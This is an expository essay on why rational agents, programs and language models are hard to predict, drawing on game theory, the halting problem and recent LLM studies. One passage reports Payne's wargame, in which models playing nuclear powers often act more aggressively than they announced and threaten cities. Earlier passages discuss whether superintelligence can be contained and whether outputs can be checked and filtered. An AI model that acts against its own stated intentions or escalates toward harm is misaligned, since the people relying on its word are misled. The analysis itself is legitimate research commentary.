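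Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. He proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always forecasts 0 makes no more mistakes once a sequence becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning. A modeller may therefore be able to predict a particular agent far more complex than himself, but he can't count on predicting every such agent.

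### When the agent learns the forecast

An avoider who hears the forecast doesn't need to calculate it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light and a green light. Whichever colour someone enters as the forecast, the box flashes the other. Anyone could build this counterpredictive device, yet a predictor who has to enter his forecast will always be wrong, even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the box. Vinge's principle doesn't explain this failure, because the predictor may be vastly more capable than the device.

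The difficulty arises because the forecast is one of the causes of the event. An onlooker who knows what the predictor will enter can say which light will flash. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with emphasising that the predictor's forecast is a physical event in the same world as the device, which can therefore react to it. An observer outside that world could foresee everything, because nothing inside could respond to his forecast. Rummens's later article, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), adds that the predictor inside may work out the right answer and store it in memory, but can't reveal it without making it wrong.

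Keeping a forecast secret can be difficult if the predictor wants to use it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver learns from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully as a result.

Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast even though publishing it changes how people vote. The pollster has to find a forecast that will still be true after voters react to it. Suppose that when the pollster forecasts *x* percent for a candidate, she gets 66 − 0.2*x* percent of the vote, because some supporters stay at home when she looks safe. A forecast of 60 percent would produce a vote of 54 percent, but a forecast of 55 percent would produce exactly 55.

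Scriven objects that there may be no such forecast. Suppose that a candidate will get 53 percent of the vote if the pollster forecasts that she will lose, but only 48 percent if he forecasts that she will win, because 5 percent of the electorate will then desert her. Either forecast would be wrong, even though no voter is trying to prove the pollster wrong. Ismael observes that such effects are common in elections and on the stock market, but negligible when forecasting the tides in New Zealand.

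### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour. The second program would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop otherwise, so the first program would be wrong about it. Dorst notes that this has the same structure as the puzzle about the counterpredictive device. The second program can always finish running the first, because the first must always produce an answer in a finite time.

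In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use Turing's result to argue that no program can reliably determine whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. They imagine a program that runs some other program, in isolation from the outside world, and then does something harmful. It causes harm only if the other program stops, so a perfect harm-checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can run any program.

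*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers that the proof is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no general method can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs are predictable, but they doubt that this helps with superintelligence, because the methods for proving software safe work only on highly restricted programs and inputs.

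Their assumption matters, because a single program that can run any other program raises the halting problem again. CSER replies that designers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. The proof also applies only when there is no time limit. As with Deep Blue, someone with a copy of a program and its exact input can run it to see its next million steps. This may take too much computation, or the input may be unknown, but those obstacles are different from the one Turing discovered.

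Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* that, because of the halting problem, sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably and perfect alignment is unattainable. Here too, the halting problem rules out a prediction method that works for every system and every input, but a modeller may still be able to predict a given system in the situations it actually encounters.

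In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend building AI systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so in principle someone could check its output for every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because even a 100-bit input, about a dozen characters of text, has 2^100 possible values, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion a second. Melo and colleagues instead suggest checking each output as the system produces it and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default. Nobody then has to predict the output, but someone still has to write a program that identifies which outputs are acceptable.

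## Matching pennies between players who do not know each other's payoffs

Scriven's avoider wanted above all to surprise the predictor. Two players who only want to win a game can similarly spoil each other's forecasts, even if both are perfectly rational. In matching pennies, players A and B simultaneously turn a penny each to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B pays A a dollar, and if they differ, A pays B a dollar. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. As with the penalty taker and the goalkeeper, each can then predict only the other's probabilities.

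The economists Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, replace the dollar with four different prizes:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A still wants the pennies to match, and B wants them to differ. They play once a day, and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for one. Foster and Young prove that in games like this, at least one of two perfectly rational players will never learn to forecast the other's probabilities.

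### From a forecast to a choice

Suppose first that both players care only about today's prize. Over ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, and tails is next in the pattern. If A forecasts tails, his best response is to play tails for certain. But if B is good at forecasting too, she expects A to play tails, so she plays heads, and A's forecast is wrong.

Whatever pattern the players have noticed, if both choose a side for certain and each foresees the other's choice, one of them knows they are about to lose and would do better to switch. So both forecasts can be good only if at least one player chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities.

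A rational player chooses at random only if both sides are worth exactly the same to her. For example, suppose that a coke is worth 3 to B, a bag of chips is worth 1, and buying A either of his prizes costs her 1. If she thinks A will play heads with probability *p*, her expected utilities are

heads: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p  tails: p × 3 − (1 − p) × 1 = 4p − 1

These are equal only when *p* is 1/3, so in equilibrium A must play heads a third of the time. He cannot work this out, because the figure depends on how much B likes coke.

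In Foster and Young's example, B's experience so far leads her to forecast heads with probability 0.127. With the utilities above, heads is worth 0.746 to her and tails −0.492, so she plays heads for certain. She would still play heads for certain if her forecast were 0.333, where heads would be worth 0.334 and tails 0.332.

The probability that B's forecast leaves her exactly indifferent between her two moves is zero. Foster and Young assume that each player's utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before the first day. B's forecast on day eleven depends only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days of play can go in 4^10 ways, or about a million, so there are at most about a million forecasts she might make. Each one would leave her indifferent only if her utilities satisfied one exact equation, and the probability that randomly drawn utilities do so is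 zero. The number of possible histories is finite on every later day too, so the probability that she is ever indifferent is also zero.

The same is true of A, so both players choose a side with certainty every day, and the loser has always made a bad forecast. For example, if B loses when both play tails, she must have thought the probability of A playing heads was at least 1/3, when it was 0. Foster and Young credit this argument to the economist James Jordan, who used it in 1993 to show that shortsighted players cannot learn an equilibrium that requires them to randomise.

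### The theorem for players who look ahead

Patient players have more options. They might, for example, settle into taking turns to win, which would be perfectly predictable and require no randomising. Foster and Young's theorem rules this out, but Jordan's argument doesn't.

Their definition of learning to predict is lenient. Let *p_t* be the probability a player forecasts for the other's action on day *t*, and *q_t* the probability with which the other actually chooses it. The player learns to predict if the average squared error goes to zero:

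(1/T) × Σ (p_t − q_t)² → 0 as T → ∞

The sum runs over the first *T* days. A player can keep making bad forecasts for ever and still learn to predict, provided the bad forecasts become rare enough. A player who is completely wrong only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 100 errors by day 10,000, for an average squared error of 0.01, and the average keeps falling. A player who is wrong by 0.5 every tenth day has not learned to predict, because the average stays at about 0.025.

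The theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins. Each player knows the range of possible changes but sees only those to their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, value future payoffs less than present ones, and learn about each other only from the moves they see. If the changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever the players believed at the start, whatever method they use to learn, and however far ahead they look.

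The proof starts by supposing that both players forecast well over a long stretch of matching pennies, in which a win is worth about 1 and a loss about −1. Each can secure an average of about 0 by tossing a fair coin every day. One player's gain is roughly the other's loss, so if both forecast accurately, neither can expect much more than 0. Now suppose that A is almost certain to play heads today. B foresees this, so she can win today and toss a fair coin from tomorrow, which is worth clearly more than 0 to her. That contradicts what she can expect, so A must be randomising, and by the same reasoning so must B, every day of the stretch. (This is also why they cannot take turns to win. Whoever was due to lose would do better to switch sides and toss coins afterwards.)

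A player who randomises every day must expect the same total payoff from playing heads throughout the stretch as from playing tails. Foster and Young show that if the stretch is long enough and the other features of the player's payoffs are held fixed, at most one average payoff from heads makes the two equal. The probability of drawing that value is zero, so there are almost no payoffs for which both players learn to predict each other.

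A corollary extends the result to any game with finitely many players and actions, if the payoffs are shifted by normally distributed random amounts. The corollary is much weaker than the original result because it shows only that the probability of failure is above zero, and in some games that probability may be tiny.

### What the players lack

Neither player is more capable than the other, and the theorem puts no limit on how much either can calculate, so Vinge's principle doesn't explain the failure. Becoming cleverer would not help, because the theorem covers every way of learning from the other's moves. A less rational opponent would be easier to predict. If A kept alternating whatever happened, B would soon win every day.

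An outside observer may also do better than the players. Suppose both use fictitious play, best responding to how often the other has chosen heads so far. In matching pennies, each player's share of heads then approaches its equilibrium probability, although neither player ever randomises. An observer could predict that A will play heads on about a third of the days in a long period, while the players keep getting individual days wrong. The observer could also infer something about B's utilities from A's choices, because B's utilities determine A's equilibrium share of heads.

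The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. It assumes that a player will abandon tails completely because heads is worth 0.002 more, which is convenient in economics but describes real people poorly. If B doesn't care about differences smaller than 0.01, she is willing to randomise whenever her forecast is within about 0.0017 of 1/3, which now has a nonzero probability. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of this kind, who settle for nearly the best response and replace their theory of an opponent when his recent moves contradict it. A noisy choice rule also removes the need for exact indifference, because the player's probabilities then change gradually with the values of the options. Foster and Young's proof therefore doesn't show that real players can't learn to predict each other, though this doesn't guarantee that they will.

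### A grain of truth

Eight years earlier, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) had reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Its players are Bayesian, and each starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, where a strategy is a complete plan that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior meets this condition, the players eventually forecast one another accurately. If they also best respond to their beliefs, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

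B can learn to forecast A's moves even if she gives A's real strategy only a small prior probability, because wrong strategies lose probability whenever they forecast worse than the real one. Suppose that prior is 0.001. Whatever moves A makes, B's overall forecast gives the whole sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the real strategy gives it. However long they play, her total surprise can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the strategy from the start by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, so her forecasts can't stay much worse than that person's.

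Together, the two theorems imply that in Foster and Young's game at least one player almost always lacks a grain of truth. Foster and Young show how this happens with a prior that looks reasonable. Suppose each player believes the other chooses by tossing the same biased coin every day, and at first considers every bias equally likely. After ten days, A has played heads six times and B five times. Using the standard formula for this prior, (heads + 1) / (days + 2), B predicts that A will play heads with probability 7/12, or about 0.58, and A predicts that B will play heads with probability 0.5.

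B's forecast is well above 1/3, so she plays tails with certainty. If A likes ice cream a little more than milk shakes and minds buying the other two prizes equally, he plays heads with certainty. Each forecasts that the other will choose roughly like a fair coin, but neither is choosing at random. On other days their forecasts will have changed, so they will choose differently, again with certainty. Each follows a plan that depends on the other's past moves and is sure that the other does not follow such a plan.

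### Priors that exclude the strategies they lead to

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows why replacing the coin-tossing prior with a wider one is not enough. Both players in its model know all the payoffs, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about payoffs.

He begins with players who consider only three strategies possible: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin every day. A Bayesian can learn to predict any of them. But a player who expects to learn which one the opponent is using will plan to exploit it. The player who wants to match might naturally plan to guess on the first day and then copy the opponent's first move every day after that. This plan is a best response to the prior, but it isn't one of the three strategies, so an opponent with the same prior has ruled it out.

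If we add the copying plan to the list, the best response becomes a more complicated plan that can also exploit copiers. Nachbar proves that this always happens in matching pennies if the set of strategies meets modest conditions. The set must treat the two players alike and not depend on the payoffs. It must contain trivial variations on each of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic one that chooses only actions the randomising strategy might choose. The strategies that depend only on the last five moves form such a set, as do those that a finite computer program can carry out. For any such set, no prior lets both players learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find a best response within it.

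To see why, take any deterministic strategy *s* for A. Some strategy for B beats *s* every day, and it is in B's set because it is only a variation on *s*. If A can learn to predict B's strategy, then by following *s* he would eventually foresee each loss and still not avoid it. A best response would avoid those losses, so *s* isn't one. Randomising doesn't help A, because a random strategy can be a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too.

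A player also cannot solve the problem by considering every possible strategy. As with Legg's sequences, for any forecaster, some strategy always does the opposite of what the forecaster expects. Nachbar shows that that strategy's probabilities differ from the forecasts by at least 0.5 every day.

Nachbar concludes only that open-minded priors don't guarantee that players will predict each other, which is a weaker claim than Foster and Young's. Players could still succeed if their priors happened to fit together before the game began, but then learning would not explain how they reached equilibrium. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy in the set, and shows that this is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers. Norman's main examples are coordination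 games, in which players want to make matching choices and so have no reason to act against a correct forecast.

Before 2016, researchers knew of only small sets of strategies that contained their own best responses. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under each strategy in the set, a player cooperates until a chosen day or until the other player defects, and always defects after that. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the set. This no longer holds if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

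### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

If both players try to avoid priors altogether by simulating each other, neither program ever finishes, because A's program runs B's to see what she will do, and B's runs A's. People usually stop this regress after a step or two.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Programs can ask the oracle whether a particular program, given a particular input, will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher and no if it is lower. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The program being asked about may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be correct even after they have influenced that program's output.

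A program that queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then does the opposite, resembles Ismael's counterpredictive device. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The oracle may also answer randomly about programs that never stop, so nobody can use it to solve the halting problem.

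A player can use the oracle to choose a best response. He writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V_H − V_T + 1) / 2, where *V_H* and *V_T* are the values of heads and tails to him on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes if heads is better and no if tails is better, and he plays heads on a yes and tails on a no. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is a best response. In ordinary matching pennies, the oracle's only consistent answers make both players indifferent, and its randomness makes each of them play heads half the time.

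Leike and colleagues consider the set of all programs with access to one such oracle. This set contains every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out. They prove that it also contains a best response to any prior over the set, provided a program can approximate that prior from below. A Bayesian player can therefore have a grain of truth even when the opponents are equally powerful Bayesians.

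Bayesian players may not play well if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, and either could do better by changing. But each has a prior that gives a high probability to never earning anything again if it departs from its routine, so neither experiments. Leike and colleagues propose Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. This makes the players explore, and the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches one in any game that a program can describe. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*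 (2016), contains the proofs for games with several players.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. If the players know the game, repeat it forever and share an oracle, ordinary Bayesians eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium without Thompson sampling, even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads or tails at random, about equally often.

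No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each of its answers that converge to the right one. We can stop the program at any time, but we can't tell how close its latest guess is. Wyeth and colleagues show that strategies for which their convergence results hold can be approximated in the same way.

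### How both results can be true

Foster and Young's players fail because their forecasts never leave them exactly indifferent. The oracle's answers affect the players' forecasts and can make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this is possible because their set of strategies is countable, meaning its members can be listed one by one, and because they don't shift the payoffs by arbitrary random real numbers. If a number is drawn at random from a continuous range, almost certainly no program can compute it, even with the oracle's help. A player with such a payoff would generally use a strategy outside the set, so the opponent's prior would have no grain of truth.

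Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set violates his condition about deterministic strategies. Suppose a player numbers all the programs, asks the oracle on day *t* what program number *t* would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one differs from this player's choice on at least one day.

The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is harder to defend. A player who consults a different oracle might use a strategy that the others' priors exclude, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then not apply. Wyeth and colleagues accept that the assumption is hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

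## Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists use a game to measure how far people reason about each other's reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' choices, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The game is often called the beauty contest, because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

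Everyone in this game wants the same prize and knows that the others want it too, so, unlike in matching pennies, nobody has to guess an opponent's preferences. The game also has a single equilibrium, which doesn't require anyone to choose at random. A modeller might therefore expect the players' choices to be easy to predict.

### From 50 down to 0

Suppose a player thinks the others will choose at random. Their average will be about 50, so her best guess is two-thirds of that, or 33.3. If she expects the others to reason this far too, she should guess 22.2. Another step takes her to 14.8 and the next to 9.9. After *n* steps the guess is

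50 × (2/3)ⁿ

which gets ever closer to 0.

The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If everyone guessed 30, the target would be 20, and anyone who guessed slightly lower would win the whole prize. The same incentive to guess lower exists whenever somebody guesses more than 0, because the target is always below the highest guess.

### What people guess

Nagel ran ten sessions of the game for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), each with 15 to 18 people seated far apart in a classroom. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) a round. The target was two-thirds of the average in four of the sessions, which had 67 players in all, and half or four-thirds of the average in the others.

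In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.73. Nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to either 33.3 or 22.2, with few in between, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond. When the target was half the average, the clusters moved to around 25 and 12.5, so the players were responding to the rule.

The two-thirds version also shows where people start their reasoning. A player could start from 100 instead of 50, by noticing that the target can't exceed 66.7, then that nobody who knows this should guess above 44.4, and so on. When the target is half the average, both starting points lead to the same numbers (50, 25, 12.5), so we can't tell from the guesses which one players used. When the target is two-thirds of the average, starting from 100 leads to 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and Nagel found that starting from 50 explained the guesses better.

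Two-thirds of 36.73 is 24.5, so a player who guessed 0 would have missed the target by 24.5. Ignoring the small effect of that player's own guess on the average, anyone who guessed between 0 and 49 would have been closer. The equilibrium guess of 0 does badly in other groups too. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average is typically between 20 and 35, which puts the target between 13.3 and 23.3. Guesses fall towards 0 if the same group keeps playing, but 0 is too low in the first round.

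Stockfish was similarly poor at predicting weak chess players, who often missed the best move. In the guessing game, though, the best guess depends on what other people will do, so a player who works out the equilibrium and assumes everyone else has too will lose to people who reasoned less.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning is a model of players who take only a limited number of steps in reasoning about the others. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others at all, and modellers usually assume that he picks a number at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. The guesses in Nagel's data cluster around the model's predictions for levels 1 and 2.

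The model has an odd feature, which is that players at high levels do worse than those at level 2. A level-10 player thinks that everyone else is at level 9, so she guesses 0.9 and loses in any ordinary group. Camerer and colleagues avoid this with their cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player who takes *k* steps believes that the others are a mixture of everyone who takes fewer. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution:

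f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The median estimate from 24 sets of guessing-game data was 1.61, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 for games that nobody has yet tested. Each player knows the relative shares of the types below her own and rescales them to add up to one:

g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

With τ at 1.5, for example, a two-step player thinks that 40 percent of the others choose at random and 60 percent take one step. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

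| Steps | Share of players (%) | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Guess in the level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13 | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 22.8 | 9.9 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the group's average guess is 33.5, so the target is 22.3. Players who reason through more steps guess closer to the target, but steps beyond the fourth bring them almost no closer.

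The same model also explains why equilibrium sometimes predicts well. In one game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is very close to the equilibrium number even when they play only once, and Camerer and colleagues show that players who take one or two steps of reasoning would produce this result. The model is less successful when only two people play the guessing game. The lower of two numbers is always closer to two-thirds of their average, so 0 can't lose. The model therefore predicts that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will choose 0, but far fewer people do in experiments.

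### Who can predict whom

A level-2 player has an exact model of a level-1 player, so she correctly expects him to guess 33.3. He has no such model of her because he thinks that everyone else chooses at random. To him, her guess of 22.2 is no more likely than a guess of 80, and if he saw her win with it, he would put it down to luck. She is in the same position with a level-3 player. At every level, players can predict those below them but have no model of anyone at their own level or above.

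The cognitive hierarchy model has the same asymmetry, since each player assigns zero probability to anyone taking as many steps as she does. Her prior therefore lacks a grain of truth whenever such players are present. Camerer and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that people overrate their own relative skill. They also tested a version in which players recognise others who take the same number of steps, but it fitted five data sets less well.

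A weak chess player can at least predict that he will lose to a champion. The level-1 player expects to win, so he gets both the other players' guesses and the outcome wrong.

### Why depth is not like skill at chess

The level-1 player's mistake is easy to correct. Once somebody explains the rule, he can reach each higher level with one more multiplication by two-thirds. The level-100 guess is 50 × (2/3)^100, or about 0.0000000000000001, which anyone can find with a calculator. In chess, by contrast, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to consider by the number of legal moves, often 30 or more. A novice who knows the rules still can't find the champion's move by repeating a step he has already mastered.

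Vinge's principle therefore has little to do with why the guessing game is hard to predict. A player needs to know how many steps of reasoning the others will take, and she can learn this only from evidence about them. A single guess is not enough evidence, because someone who guesses 33 may be unable to reason any further, or may be able to take ten steps but believe that everyone else is choosing at random. These two players would guess differently against game theorists.

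### Language models up to level 10

If reasoning more deeply only means repeating the same step, a computer program should be able to go much deeper than people do. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They avoided the guessing game because so much has been written about it that a model might repeat a memorised answer.

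They also needed games in which every level leads to a different choice. Many games fail this test. Suppose two people each claim some items from a pile, and neither gets anything if their claims overlap. The best response is to claim whatever the other person leaves. A level-2 player therefore claims exactly what a level-0 player does, and nobody watching could tell them apart. Zhang and Sarkar adapted three existing games and built a new one for five players in a ring:

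| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | Receive the number you choose, from 50 to 70, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below your opponent's or 8 if it is exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and pay your bid even if you lose | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Demand game | Demand 1 to 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both are met. Otherwise the lower one is paid at 80 percent and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
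| Ring | Receive the number you choose, from 1 to 20, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below your left neighbour's and 3 if it is exactly 7 above your right neighbour's | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

The ring shows when a model is following a pattern instead of working out each best response. Subtracting 3 every time gives 8 at level 4, but the correct answer is 18.

In the first part of the study, the instructions specified how deeply each model's opponents reasoned, from level 0 to level 9, so the right choices ran from level 1 to level 10. DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen made exactly the right choice in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. DeepSeek and Qwen did nearly as well in the ring as in the other games, but Gemma had its lowest score there. Sonnet was exactly right in only 41 to 54 percent of trials, but it was within one level in at least 91 percent. It worked out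 each best response correctly but usually stopped one step early against opponents above level 3. Above that level, the instructions named the opponent's level instead of describing the opponent in words, which may have contributed.

Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models' stated reasoning matched their choices. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted from each written chain of reasoning the move that the player said it expected from its opponent. When the models knew their opponent's level, the stated expectation and the choice almost always implied the same depth of reasoning. The comparison leaves out trials where either was unclear, so the true agreement may be somewhat lower. Agreement also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the choice.

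In the second part, the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves, which the researchers generated with a noisy choice rule. With the least noisy records, the models chose correctly in 80 to 91 percent of trials in the money-request game, 55 to 66 percent in the ring, 10 to 18 percent in the auction and under 3 percent in the demand game.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring depth from play is much harder for the models, but their scoring probably exaggerates the drop. They count a choice as right only if it is the best response to an opponent who never deviates from its level, and the opponents in the records did deviate. By the study's formula, a level-1 bidder in the auction bids 1 about 67 percent of the time and 2 about 22 percent. Against that bidder, a bid of 3 is worth 8.1 on average and a bid of 2 is worth 7.4, but only 2 counts as right. The models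 were within one level of the bid counted as right in 77 to 90 percent of auction trials, which is consistent with allowing for these deviations. In the demand game, the best reply to a level-1 record is to demand 15, which is worth about 10.5, but the study counts a demand of 18 as right, which is worth 5.9.

One apparent mismatch between reasoning and choice has the same problem. At the deepest level of the money-request game, the models' reasoning correctly predicted that the opponent would ask for 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50. Asking for 50 would have been worth 74 if the opponent were certain to ask for 52. But the opponent in the records was noisy, so asking for 50 was worth only about 68, and 70 was the better choice.

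### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

The players in these games have simple goals that everyone knows. In a real crisis, each side must also work out what the other wants and whether it means what it says. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with the larger nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

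On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next action. Each then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1000, but the models saw the descriptions, not the scores. They could also see how the opponent's recent actions had compared with its announcements. At nuclear levels, an accident sometimes made an action more extreme than the one chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

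| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (points) | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points (%) | 66 | 59 | 51 |
| Average amount by which the opponent exceeded the forecast (points) | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Actions within 50 points of the announcement (%) | 71.7 | 75.3 | 50.0 |
| Actions more aggressive than announced (%) | 17.8 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| Actions less aggressive than announced (%) | 10.5 | 14.8 | 25.8 |

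Claude's forecasts were the most accurate. GPT-5.2 tended to forecast more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini less. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. A formal diplomatic protest scores 3 and a border incursion scores 50, so a model that forecast a protest and faced an incursion would count as within 50 points. Near the top of the scale, neighbouring options are 50 to 150 points apart. Payne's paper is also unclear about which games the forecast figures cover. The appendix gives them for the whole tournament, but the main text gives the same errors for only the games without a deadline.

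Claude's announcements were reliable only when little was at stake. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched them 84 percent of the time. It did more than it had announced 70 percent of the time in the middle of the scale and 60 percent of the time at the top. An opponent could have corrected for this by expecting Claude to do more than it announced once the crisis became nuclear. Payne found that its opponents failed to adapt, even though they could see its record.

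### The forecasts that failed at the deadline

Nine games had no deadline except the general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of these twelve ended well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, because it held back even when it was losing. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint, and several of them kept predicting it until the end.

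In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out its nuclear threats, but that desperation might change this. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (scored 250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (scored 850) and won. In another game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, which an accident turned into an attack on cities.

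These failures could have happened even if GPT-5.2 was no more capable than its opponents. Its early restraint could have meant that it would never escalate far, or that it would do so only when the alternative was certain defeat. The two possibilities predict different behaviour only near the deadline, when it is too late to learn which is right. An opponent that considered what GPT-5.2 stood to lose on the last turn would have had more reason to expect escalation than one that extrapolated from its past actions.

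### Strategic theory and its limits here

Payne compared the games with theories about how human leaders behave in a crisis. The results fit well with the strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, and with the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of misperception. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. The models also reasoned at length about credibility, as the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining would suggest.

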